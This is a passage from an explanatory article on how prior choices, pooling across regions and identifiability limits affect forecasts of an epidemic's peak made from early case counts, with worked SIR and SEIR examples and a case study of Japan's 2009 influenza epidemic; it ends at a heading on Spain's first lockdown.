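# How prior choice and pooling across regions change forecasts of an epidemic's peak made from early case counts

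## How early case counts are turned into a forecast of the peak

An epidemic's peak is the day or week with the most reported new cases. Hospitals need to know its size and date to plan how many beds they will need and when. Forecasters often estimate both while cases are still rising. They fit a mathematical model of transmission to the counts so far, then run it forward until the simulated cases start to fall. A short-horizon forecast uses a few weeks of counts to predict a peak expected within weeks. Many different peaks are compatible with the same early counts, so the forecast depends a good deal on the forecaster's assumptions about the disease or information from other places.

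Most published epidemic forecasts are for dates nearer than the peak. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines forecasts from dozens of modelling groups each week during the influenza season. According to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), the combined forecast from early December covered the current week and the next two. It put national admissions for the week ending 19 December between 14,200 and 53,300, nearly a fourfold range. A peak forecast usually has to look further ahead, to a date that is itself unknown.

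### The SIR model

The usual starting point is a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups and describes the flows between them. The simplest has three groups: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). In a population of N people, the SIR equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

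The transmission rate β is the average number of contacts a person has per day, multiplied by the chance that a contact between a susceptible and an infectious person passes on the infection. A fraction I/N of each person's contacts are with infectious people, so each susceptible person becomes infected at a rate of βI/N. The incidence, which is the number of new infections per day, is therefore βSI/N. Newly infected people move from S to I, and the number in I at any moment is the prevalence. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so γI of them move to R each day, and the average infectious period is 1/γ.

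The equations simplify transmission by assuming a fixed population, lasting immunity, no delay between infection and infectiousness, and constant rates, as Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*. The equations also assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation simplifies to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. I therefore grows exponentially at the rate r = β − γ. If β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25 per day, then r is 0.25 per day and cases double about every 2.8 days. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. In the SIR model it equals β/γ, which is 2 in this example.

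### Exposed people and unreported cases

Most infections take some time to become infectious. The SEIR model adds an exposed group (E) for people in that interval, who leave it at rate κ. Surveillance also misses many infections, and a reporting fraction ρ accounts for the gap. In the version that Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, use, the equations for S and R are the same as in the SIR model, those for E and I are

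$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \kappa E \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E - \gamma I,$$

and the expected number of newly reported cases per day is ρκE. A case enters the count, in other words, when the person becomes infectious, and only with probability ρ.

Adding an exposed group changes the relationship between the growth rate, r, and R0. In *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, Ma (2020) derives R0 = 1 + r/γ for the SIR model and R0 = (r + κ)(r + γ)/(κγ) for the SEIR model. If cases grow at 0.1 per day, the SIR formula gives an R0 of 1.4 for a four-day infectious period and 1.8 for an eight-day one. With a four-day infectious period and two days of latency, the SEIR formula gives 1.68. Forecasters can estimate r from case counts alone, but they have to get the infectious and latent periods from elsewhere.

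The reporting fraction can also change. In Australia's severe 2017 influenza season, people with symptoms became more likely to seek care and be tested, so a larger share of infections was recorded. Moss, Zarebski and colleagues were issuing weekly forecasts for Australian cities that year. Until the end of July, they predicted peaks of ordinary size in early August, and experts agreed. *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts* (2019) describes how the group later reran the forecasts, using a weekly online survey of symptoms and testing to adjust the reporting probabilities. The adjusted forecasts would have predicted later and larger peaks. They performed better than the originals in Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney but worse in Perth, where much of the data came from hospital patients, who are tested regardless of public concern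 about flu.

### Why growth stops

Each infection removes a susceptible person, so exponential growth cannot last. In the SIR model the infectious group stops growing when βS/N has fallen to γ, which happens when the susceptible share of the population reaches 1/R0. With an R0 of 2, that is the moment when half the population has caught the infection. If nearly everyone was susceptible at the start, the share of the population infectious at that moment is

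$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0} - \frac{\ln R_0}{R_0},$$

or about 15% for an R0 of 2 and 6% for an R0 of 1.5.

In an SIR model, prevalence peaks when the susceptible share of the population, S/N, falls to 1/R0. Incidence peaks earlier. Setting the derivative of βSI/N to zero shows that new infections are highest when S/N = 1/R0 + I/N. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.25 per day, incidence peaks when about 64% of people remain susceptible, roughly three days before prevalence does. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications* that almost all surveillance data record incidence, although the better-known formulas for the peak describe prevalence. They show that fitting incidence data as if they were prevalence biases the estimates of β and γ.

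An epidemic can also peak because people change their behavior. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) modified an SEIR model so that transmission falls as daily deaths rise. Infections in their simulations peaked while most of the population was still susceptible, then often settled on a plateau. The plateau's height depends on how strongly people react. For a population of ten million with an R0 of 3, a 1% fatality rate and a reaction that halves transmission at 50 deaths a day, their simplest formula gives a plateau of about 100 deaths a day, which corresponds to 10,000 new infections a day, or 0.1% of the population.

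Even after a wave has passed, case counts may not be enough to tell whether immunity or reduced transmission ended it. Grinsztajn and colleagues fitted an SEIR model to Switzerland's first COVID-19 wave, from February to June 2020. Their early versions held transmission constant, so only immunity could bring cases down, and most runs of the fitting algorithm settled on a reporting fraction between 0.3% and 0.8%. At the lower figure, the 30,994 reported cases would imply more than ten million infections, more than the population of Switzerland. Allowing transmission to fall after the lockdown of 17 March did not fix this, because the model could still fit the decline through immunity. The estimates became plausible once the group added data from a Geneva survey that had found antibodies in 83 of 775 people. The estimated reporting fraction rose to 3.3%, and the lockdown was estimated to have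 cut transmission by 73%.

Forecasting is harder before the peak, since a change in behaviour or policy may not have happened yet. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tests an SEIR model, a statistical model and a combination of the two on a simulated epidemic just before an abrupt rise in transmission. None of them predicted the rise, and none could have, because the data up to that day contained no sign of it. The same applies to an abrupt fall. Some modellers therefore include people's reactions to the epidemic in their equations. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) lets compliance with protective measures respond to perceived risk and cost, and estimates the strength of that response from hospital data. This works only to the extent that people's future reactions resemble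 their past ones, and it adds quantities to estimate.

### A Bayesian fit, step by step

Fitting means finding values of β, γ and the other unknowns that agree with the counts. A Bayesian fit begins with a prior, a probability distribution for what the forecaster believes about each unknown before using the data. Grinsztajn and colleagues illustrate this with a 1978 influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, where 512 of 763 boys fell ill within two weeks. For β they chose a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and for γ one with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5, both cut off at zero.

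Such numbers are hard to judge by eye, so the group simulated 1,000 outbreaks from the priors alone. This gave a prior predictive distribution, which is the range of epidemics that the model and its priors imply before any data are used. Some simulated outbreaks put almost every boy in bed, while others came late or died out quickly. The group accepted these wide priors because the school data were informative. They warn that priors need much more care when the data are sparse and the model is more complicated.

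The next step is to define the likelihood, the probability of the observed counts for given parameter values. The equations give an expected count for each day, and a probability distribution describes how the observed counts vary around it. The Poisson distribution is the simplest choice, but *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) notes that daily counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Grinsztajn and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the additional variation.

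Bayes' rule then combines the two:

$$p(\theta \mid Y) \propto p(\theta)\, p(Y \mid \theta),$$

where θ stands for the unknown parameters and Y for the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the parameters after taking the data into account. It rarely has a neat formula, so software draws thousands of parameter sets from it, with the more probable values turning up more often. For the school, 4,000 draws gave an R0 of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 3.9. The interval is fairly narrow because the data cover the whole outbreak, decline included. A forecaster in the rising phase has only the left half of the curve.

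To forecast the peak, the forecaster runs the equations past the last observed day for each draw, applies the reporting fraction and adds random scatter. The result is one simulated curve of reported cases, and its highest point gives a peak date and a peak size. Across 4,000 draws, the median date and median size are the point forecasts, and the range that holds the middle 95% of each is its 95% prediction interval.

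Averaging simulated curves before finding the peak can give a lower forecast than finding each curve's peak first. If two equally probable curves both peak at 1,000 cases, one on day 40 and the other on day 60, every simulated peak is 1,000, but the average of the curves may never rise much above 500. Reading the peak off the averaged curve would then roughly halve the forecast. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* avoids this problem by running each fitted model to the end of the season and calculating the peak from the resulting trajectory.

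### Fits without an explicit prior

Maximum likelihood estimation uses no prior and searches for the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. Least squares searches for the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the counts. Ma notes that least squares implicitly assumes that errors on different days are independent, symmetric and equally important. Epidemic counts tend to violate these assumptions, since today's cases cause tomorrow's and large counts vary more than small ones. Karami and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the best fit by generating many artificial datasets around the fitted curve, refitting the model to each, and measuring the spread of the results.

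These methods have implicit priors, because their search needs limits and the limits rule out some values. In a test on simulated data, Karami and colleagues let β, γ and κ range from 0 to 25 per day in the least-squares fit, and gave one of their Bayesian fits a uniform prior over the same range. When both fits assume the same normal errors, the best least-squares fit is also the most probable point of that Bayesian posterior. A uniform prior also makes some kinds of epidemic more likely than others. If γ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 25 per day, there is a 96% chance that the average infectious period is shorter than one day. If β has the same prior, there is a 50% chance that R0 is below 1, in which case no epidemic occurs.

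### Information from other regions

When several regions report cases, the forecaster must also decide how much each region's data should influence the forecasts for the others. With no pooling, each region is fitted separately. With complete pooling, all regions share a single set of parameters, as if they were samples of one epidemic. With partial pooling, each region keeps its own parameters, but the forecaster assumes that these come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the regions together. This pulls the estimates for a region with little data towards the group average, by an amount that a simple shrinkage formula can express.

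*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) recommends trying complete pooling first, because it has the fewest parameters and tends to predict unseen data more robustly than separate fits. Its drawback is that it ignores real differences between regions. Epidemic software now makes partial pooling easy. In the R package that *Epidemia* (2021) describes, a short term in the model formula partially pools the parameters used to model the regions' reproduction numbers.

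### How forecasts are judged

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is its point error, the distance between the predicted and observed values, such as five days or 300 cases. The average of this distance over many forecasts is the mean absolute error. Neither measure reflects how certain the forecaster was. Coverage does, because it is the share of prediction intervals that contain the outcome, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Ma simulated 400 epidemics and estimated the growth rate of each by fitting a logistic curve, a simple S-shaped formula for cumulative cases. The confidence intervals were narrow, and only 43% of them contained the true rate.

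Anyone can achieve high coverage with absurdly wide intervals, so width has to count as well. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

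Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points. Suppose one forecaster gives an interval of 300 to 450 cases for the peak and another gives 200 to 900. If the peak is 400, they score 150 and 700, the widths of their intervals. If it is 500, the narrow interval scores 150 + 40 × 50 = 2,150 and the wide one still scores 700.

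The weighted interval score (WIS) extends this to a whole set of intervals. With K intervals and a predictive median m, it is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

If the forecaster supplies only a median, the score equals the absolute error. The score is also proper, meaning that forecasters gain nothing by reporting anything but what they believe. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) used it, along with coverage, to judge forecasts of US influenza admissions one to four weeks ahead. In 2021–22, only six of 23 models beat a simple baseline.

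Peak forecasts are harder to score than forecasts of weekly counts. A region has only one peak per wave, so estimating coverage requires data from many regions or seasons. For a new disease, it may be unclear which peak to score, since a larger wave can follow. Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring the highest weekly incidence within a moving time window.

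## A simulated epidemic: why the rising curve leaves the peak open

Forecasters can test a fitting method on a simulated epidemic because they already know the parameters that the fit should recover. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an SIR epidemic that roughly resembles New York City's in early 2020. They used a transmission rate β of 0.21 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.07 per day, in a population of ten million with one infectious person at the start. R0 is therefore 3, the average infectious period is about 14 days and the growth rate r is 0.14 per day. By day 80 about 1% of the population has caught the infection, and prevalence peaks around day 120.

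The group added random noise to the daily number of new infections, estimated β and γ by maximum likelihood, and repeated this 1,000 times. The fits used data up to about the peak, by which time more than half the population had been infected. Even so, the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. On a graph of β against γ, the estimates lay close to a line with a slope of 1. When the estimate of β was too high, the estimate of γ was too high by nearly the same amount, so their difference, r, barely changed. If r is 0.14, an R0 of 1.88 means that people are infectious for about 6 days, and an R0 of 5.01 means about 29 days.

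The noise in this experiment was heavy, with a constant standard deviation of about 31,600 infections a day. That is roughly a ninth of the true number at the peak but twice the true number on day 80. Less noise would have given a narrower range of R0, but the estimates would still have spread along the same line because of the SIR equations themselves.

### Why different epidemics look alike before the peak

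Early growth depends only on r, so adding 0.02 to both β and γ leaves it unchanged. Melikechi and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on how far apart two such epidemics must be. Suppose a share i₀ of the population is infectious at the start, and the pair (β, γ) moves by a distance ε in any direction. By day t, the susceptible and infectious shares together differ from their original values by at least about

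$$\frac{\varepsilon}{r\sqrt{2}}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right) i_0.$$

The differences are smallest when β and γ change by equal amounts, so that r stays the same. In numerical checks with R0 between 1.5 and 12, the bound held for roughly the first 80% of the time to the peak.

For the simulated New York, a move of 0.03 along the line gives a β of 0.231, a γ of 0.091 and an R0 of 2.5 instead of 3. On day 60, the bound on the gap is about 670 people, compared with about 6,700 cumulative infections. The gap grows as fast as the epidemic, so it stays near 10% of cumulative infections. A forecaster who is unsure of the reporting fraction or the initial number of infectious people could explain a 10% difference in level just as well by adjusting either one.

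Noise can hide much larger differences. The group considered a forecaster who has 60 days of perfectly reported infections, with 20% noise, and tests the hypothesis that β is 0.21 and γ is 0.07. If the true values were about 0.165 and 0.025, which give an R0 of 6.7, a test at the 5% significance level would fail to reject the hypothesis half the time.

A model is structurally identifiable if perfect data would be compatible with only one set of parameter values. It is practically identifiable if a forecaster can tell different values apart using the limited, noisy data available. The model of the simulated New York epidemic is structurally identifiable, because only one pair of β and γ reproduces the daily infections exactly, but many other pairs come close enough that it is not practically identifiable.

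The problem is worse in the SEIR model, which has a third rate to estimate. In *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 days of an SEIR epidemic and tried to estimate all three rates from different parts of it. Over 95% of 1,000 attempts came within 0.1% of the true values when they used noise-free data from days 50 to 100. Estimates from days 0 to 50, before the peak, varied widely, and a Bayesian fit did no better. The parameter sets that matched the early data shared a growth rate but otherwise differed greatly. The group concluded that a forecaster at this stage must already know two of the rates to estimate the third.

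The SEIR model can also be structurally unidentifiable. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) show in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that swapping the rate of becoming infectious with the recovery rate, and adjusting the starting numbers to match, leaves the prevalence curve unchanged. In their example, about 80% of the fitting runs ended at the swapped values. The swapped solution requires a susceptible group 2.1 times the size of the population, so a forecaster who knows the population's size and trusts the scale of the data can rule it out.

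This second kind of ambiguity does not affect a forecast of the observed curve, because the rival parameter sets produce identical curves, including the peak. Practical non-identifiability makes peak forecasts differ, because curves that nearly coincide during the rise can separate before the peak.

### Three epidemics with the same growth rate

Three simulated SIR epidemics in a city of one million all grow at 0.20 per day. On day 0, each has ten new infections a day, all reported, and almost everyone is susceptible. Solving the equations gives the following results.

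| β | γ | R0 | New infections per day, day 30 | Peak prevalence | Peak new infections per day | Day of peak new infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 3,840 | 301,000 | 41,500 | 49 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 3,800 | 153,000 | 35,000 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3,730 | 63,000 | 26,400 | 47 |

On day 30 the daily counts differ by 3%, much less than the usual variation in surveillance data. Yet peak prevalence differs almost fivefold, at 30% of the population in one case and 6% in the other. Peak daily infections differ by a factor of only 1.6, and the peaks fall within about two days of each other.

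The peak values are easy to check. Write s and i for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population. In an SIR epidemic that starts with almost everyone susceptible, i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0 at every moment. Combining this with the condition for peak incidence, s = 1/R0 + i, gives

$$2s = 1 + \frac{1}{R_0} + \frac{\ln s}{R_0}.$$

For an R0 of 2, s is 0.637 and i is 0.137, so daily infections are βsi = 0.40 × 0.637 × 0.137, or 3.5% of the population.

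Prevalence differs so much more than incidence because it also depends on how long people stay infectious. The average infectious period is 10 days in the first epidemic and 2.5 days in the third, so the same number of daily infections produces about four times as many infectious people in the first. Someone planning for staff absences therefore needs to know the infectious period much more precisely than someone forecasting daily cases.

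### The reporting fraction and the growth rate

Now suppose that the city reports only some of its infections. In the middle epidemic, with an R0 of 2, it reports ten cases on day 0. If the reporting fraction is 5%, there are 200 new infections that day, and if it is 50%, there are 20. The epidemic that starts with 20 has to grow tenfold to reach 200, which takes ln(10)/0.20, or about 11.5 days, so it peaks on day 45 instead of day 33. Both epidemics peak at about 35,000 new infections a day, so the reported peak is 1,750 cases a day with 5% reporting and 17,500 with 50%.

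Two weeks of data would hardly help distinguish 5% reporting from 50%. On day 14, the expected counts are 157 cases a day with 5% reporting and 164 with 50%. The first count is lower because growth has begun to slow as fewer people remain susceptible, but a growth rate of 0.197 instead of 0.200 would produce the same gap by that date.

A single approximate formula covers the date in all these examples. If the city of N people reports c₀ cases a day at the start, and a fraction ρ of infections, new cases peak after about

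$$t_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{1}{r}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{r \rho N}{c_0}\right) - a\right]$$

days, where a is 0.12, 0.26 or 0.55 for an R0 of 3, 2 or 1.5. The infectious period enters only through a, which is why it has so little effect on the date. The reporting fraction enters through a logarithm, so even a tenfold error costs days rather than months.

The growth rate r divides the whole expression. Suppose the city reports every infection and has reached day 20 of the middle epidemic, with about 540 cases a day. With R0 held at 2, the peak is 28 days away if r is 0.20, 26 days away if r is 0.22, and 31 days away if r is 0.18. The same 10% error on day 0 would move the date by four to five days, because more growth is still to come. A 10% error in r would change the size of the peak by only 10%.

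Immunity from earlier infections or vaccination has a similar effect to underreporting. In *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting* (2025), Bergström, Favero and Britton prove that reported cases alone cannot determine the transmission rate β, the reporting fraction ρ and the share π of people who are already immune, even if the recovery rate is known. Two SIR epidemics that start with equal reported prevalence follow identical reported curves if they have the same β/ρ and the same β(1 − π). For example, an epidemic with an R0 of 1.9, 30% prior immunity and 40% reporting has the same reported curve as one with an R0 of 1.33, no immunity and 28% reporting.

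Both epidemics have a ρ(1 − π) of 0.28. Multiplying this by the population gives the number of cases the city would report if every susceptible person caught the infection. For a given growth rate and infectious period, the reported peak is proportional to that number. A forecaster of reported cases therefore needs to know the combined effect of immunity and underreporting, but not each one separately. The data contain very little information about this combined effect in the early weeks, when reported cases are a tiny fraction of the number the city could eventually report.

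With real counts, the estimates can depend heavily on the assumed reporting fraction. Melikechi and colleagues fitted an SIR model to New York City's confirmed cases from 29 February to mid-March 2020, fixing the reporting fraction at values from 1% to 25%. The estimated growth rate stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 per day, but the estimated R0 rose from 1.03 to 3.58, and the average infectious period from 76 minutes to about four days. The group notes that prior knowledge would rule out values as implausible as 76 minutes. The growth rate is also suspect, because it implies that cases doubled in little more than a day. The city was expanding its testing during this period, so reported cases probably grew faster than infections.

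Which unknown matters most therefore depends on the quantity being forecast. The date of the reported peak depends mainly on the growth rate and on ρ(1 − π). The height of the reported peak depends mostly on ρ(1 − π), and much less on the infectious period in these examples. Peak prevalence depends heavily on the infectious period, because it determines R0 once the growth rate is known. The total number of infections also depends on R0. Without any change in behaviour, the three epidemics in the table would eventually infect 94%, 80% and 58% of the city.

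### How much forecasters learn as the epidemic proceeds

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how quickly a Bayesian forecaster learns each of these quantities. They simulated an SIR outbreak, generated many noisy datasets from it, and compared the prior and posterior probabilities of the true value. For a quantity u with true value u*, their measure is the average over datasets y of

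$$\log P(u^* \mid y) - \log P(u^*).$$

It is zero if the data have taught the forecaster nothing, and negative if they have led the forecaster away from the truth.

The growth rate became clear first, and after five days of observations its true value was over 25 times as probable as under the prior. By the time the outbreak peaked, the true peak date and peak prevalence were also more than 20 times as probable as at the start. R0 and the final size of the outbreak remained poorly known, and β was the hardest to estimate.

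The paper describes three phases. During exponential growth, the forecaster can discard parameter combinations with the wrong growth rate, but many combinations remain. As growth slows, those that predict the wrong peak become less plausible. After the peak, the speed of the decline gradually reveals the recovery rate, which helps to narrow down the other parameters. Much of the information about the peak therefore arrives when the peak is already close.

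These results come from a favourable case. The simulated outbreak began with 1% of the population infectious and grew at 0.55 per day, so it grew as much in five days as it would in two weeks at 0.20 per day. The forecaster also knew how the observed counts related to true prevalence, so the reporting fraction did not have to be estimated. When Case and colleagues varied the true parameters, they found that slower and smaller outbreaks were harder to learn about, even though these provided more days of data before the peak. The measure for the share of people susceptible at the start was slightly negative in a quarter of the outbreaks they tried.

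The measure also depends on the prior. A forecaster who starts with a vague idea of the peak date has more to learn than one who starts with a good estimate. The authors gave β, the recovery rate and the initial susceptible share uniform priors over wide ranges. They note that some of the early learning could have come from common-sense limits on those ranges.

With real data, even the decline may not be enough to determine the infectious period. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (*Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, 2026) fitted SIR curves to New York City's Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22. One fit had an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R0 of 1.5, and another had 25.6 days and an R0 of 5.5. The curves were almost indistinguishable by eye, with errors of 6.4% and 5.9%. They separated only in the tail, where the first eventually falls at a rate of 0.130 per day and the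 second at 0.038.

The ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial growth rate provably determines R0 if the data are perfect. Applying this to the observed slopes gave an infectious period of 10 days in New York and 22 days in London. Since both cities had the same variant, at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. Changes in behaviour and testing, which the SIR model leaves out, may also have affected the observed slopes.

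Simulations may understate how uncertain the peak is. Most draw a smooth curve and scatter the daily counts around it independently. In a real outbreak, chance also affects who infects whom, and the whole curve can be delayed if a few early infections happen not to occur. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, simulated every infection and recovery as a random event. They found that independent Gaussian noise consistently understated the resulting variation, and so made parameters look easier to identify. Their main examples had populations of 1,000, where chance matters much more than in a large city with thousands of cases.

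Narrow intervals can also miss the true value, as they did in Ma's simulations. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), Karami, Smirnova and colleagues tested 135 combinations of model, parameter and noise on simulated epidemics. By the end of the simulated data, 104 had narrow confidence intervals, with an upper limit less than about 1.26 times the lower limit. In 27 of those, fewer than 90% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

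### Data that narrow the range

The easiest way to reduce this uncertainty is to get a good estimate of the infectious period from a source other than the case counts, such as studies that follow infected people. In the table above, knowing that people are infectious for five days on average would leave only the middle row. The height of the reported peak would remain uncertain, however, because the reporting fraction would still be unknown.

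Measuring prevalence as well as new infections also helps. On day 30, the three epidemics in the table have nearly the same number of new infections, but about 13,000, 9,700 and 6,300 people are infectious. A random survey that tests for current infection could distinguish between them well before the peak. Karami and colleagues found the same benefit in their SEIR simulations. When they estimated all three rates from new cases alone, with Poisson noise, they needed 70 days of data to get confidence intervals that spanned less than a factor of ten. Adding the numbers of infectious and recovered people narrowed the intervals substantially, especially for the latent and infectious periods. Their simulations assumed complete counts of both groups, which no health agency has.

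The most direct evidence on the reporting fraction comes from serology, which tests blood samples for antibodies to estimate how many people have been infected. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics in a population of 10,000 with a true R0 of 1.9 and a known recovery rate. Their estimates of R0 had a standard deviation of 0.09 when they surveyed 1,000 people before the epidemic to measure prior immunity, and 0.27 when they surveyed the same number at the peak to measure the share of current infections that had been reported. The peak survey was less precise because it included far fewer infectious people than the earlier survey included immune people.

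Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, combined simulated case counts with a single antibody survey. They set the reporting fraction at 10% and added 40% noise to the case counts and 10% to the survey result. The survey greatly narrowed the estimates of β, the reporting fraction, and the timing and size of the peak. It did little to improve the estimate of the recovery rate, which they could already get from the shape of the curve. This study and the one by Bergström and colleagues both used cases from the entire epidemic, and Pant and colleagues leave open how much a survey would help while cases are still rising.

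In the reporting example, about 5% of the city has been infected by day 20 if the reporting fraction is 5%, and about 0.5% if it is 50%. A perfect survey of 1,000 people that day would find about 50 past infections in the first case and 5 in the second, so it could distinguish the two cases almost two weeks before the earlier possible peak. But it would cost $69,000 at the $69 per test that Pant and colleagues assume.

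Real tests give some false positives. Pant and colleagues cite specificities of 95% to 99% for COVID-19 antibody tests, so 1% to 5% of people who were never infected test positive. The survey would find about 60 positives with 5% reporting and a specificity of 99%, and about 55 with 50% reporting and a specificity of 95%. It can distinguish these reporting rates only if the forecaster knows the test's specificity well. Antibodies also take time to appear. With infections growing at 0.20 per day, a ten-day delay would cause the survey to miss about 86% of them.

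## Japan in 2009 and Spain in 2020: forecasts made before the peak

In a real epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease is often harder to estimate than the growth rate. The 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan is an extreme example. In *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, Nishiura (2011) used the country's weekly counts to test how early a simple model could have forecast the peak. The counts were national estimates, scaled up from reports by about 4,800 hospitals. Cases peaked at the end of November, in week 21 (counting the week that ended on 5 July as week 0), and eventually totalled 20.3 million.

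### A discrete-time model for Japan

Influenza takes about 2.7 days on average to pass from one person to the next, so one week of cases can include more than two rounds of infection. Nishiura therefore assumed exponential growth within each week, at a rate that changes from week to week. The model has two unknowns. One is S₀, the number of people susceptible at the start. The other is the initial reproduction number, Rᵢ, the average number of people one case infects at the start, with whatever control measures are in force. If Sₖ₋₁ people are still susceptible at the end of week k − 1, the growth rate in week k is

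$$r_k = \frac{1}{T_g}\ln\!\left(\frac{R_i S_{k-1}}{S_0}\right),$$

where T_g is 2.7 days. The expected number of cases in the following week is

$$E(C_{k+1}) = C_k\, e^{r_k \Delta t}\; \frac{(e^{r_{k+1}\Delta t} - 1)/r_{k+1}}{(e^{r_k \Delta t} - 1)/r_k},$$

where Cₖ is the count for week k and Δt is seven days. The fraction corrects for the change in growth rate between the two weeks. With an Rᵢ of 1.14 and few people yet infected, cases grow by about 40% a week. The observed count follows a Poisson distribution around the expected one, and Nishiura estimated both unknowns by maximum likelihood, without a prior.

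Cases stop growing when the number of susceptible people has fallen to S₀/Rᵢ. Each case lowers that number by one, and the growth rate depends on nothing else that changes. Treating time as continuous, the largest weekly count is therefore about

$$C_{\max} \approx \frac{\Delta t}{T_g}\left(\ln R_i - 1 + \frac{1}{R_i}\right) S_0,$$

or 2.1% of S₀ for an Rᵢ of 1.14. The forecast peak is proportional to S₀, but early growth hardly depends on it. Because the model treats recorded cases as if they were all the infections, S₀ has the same role as the reporting fraction, prior immunity and population size combined in the simulated city.

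### A peak larger than the population

With data up to week 15, six weeks before the peak, the best estimate of S₀ was 11.3 billion, more than the world's population, and its 95% confidence interval extended to about 26 trillion. With both unknowns at their best estimates, the model predicted a peak of 230 to 283 million cases in a single week, about twice Japan's population of about 120 million.

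The estimate of Rᵢ was 1.14, close to the 1.13 estimated from the whole epidemic. But the likelihood was almost the same for a very large susceptible population as for an unlimited one, and the method did not rule out impossible values.

Nishiura then repeated the week-15 fit with S₀ limited to Japan's population, and again with S₀ fixed at the value estimated from the whole epidemic. The errors below are averages over 44 weeks, including the weeks used in each fit.

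| Data used | Rᵢ | S₀ (millions) | Mean absolute error (100,000 cases a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To week 15 | 1.14 | 11,308 | 663 |
| To week 15, S₀ limited to 120 million | 1.15 | at most 120 | 2.96 |
| To week 15, S₀ fixed | 1.16 | 83.4 | 1.26 |
| To week 18 | 1.18 | 39.1 | 1.9 |
| To week 21, the peak | 1.15 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| Whole epidemic | 1.13 | 83.4 | 0.5 |

Capping S₀ at the population size reduced the error by a factor of more than 200. Any forecaster could have set that cap in week 15. Fixing S₀ at 83.4 million reduced the error further, to below that of a forecast with three more weeks of data but no cap. But nobody could have known that value in October. Nishiura suggests that antibody surveys before and during an epidemic could supply such information.

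The population limit does not make the forecast accurate. The estimate of S₀ reached the limit, so the limit determined the forecast. Nishiura warns that using this limit amounts to assuming that everyone in Japan was susceptible and fully involved in transmission. With S₀ at 120 million and Rᵢ at 1.15, the formula above gives a peak of about 2.9 million cases a week, roughly twice the 1.6 million it gives for the parameters estimated from the whole epidemic.

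A Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior on S₀ from 0 to 120 million would instead have obtained a range of values below the limit. If the counts provided little evidence for choosing among those values, the median estimate of S₀ would be near 60 million and the median peak near 1.5 million. The median would come almost entirely from the prior, even though the forecast looks good.

By week 18, the forecast peak had fallen to between 1.2 and 1.9 million cases. Nishiura found that this forecast had roughly the right shape but underestimated the weekly counts. The estimate of S₀ was less than half its eventual value. In the model, only a shortage of susceptible people can slow growth, but the seasons, public health measures and uneven mixing also affected the real epidemic. If any of these slowed growth before week 18, the estimate of S₀ would have been too low.

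From week 21 onwards, all the later counts fell within the 95% prediction intervals. By then the peak had arrived.

### Spain's first lockdown

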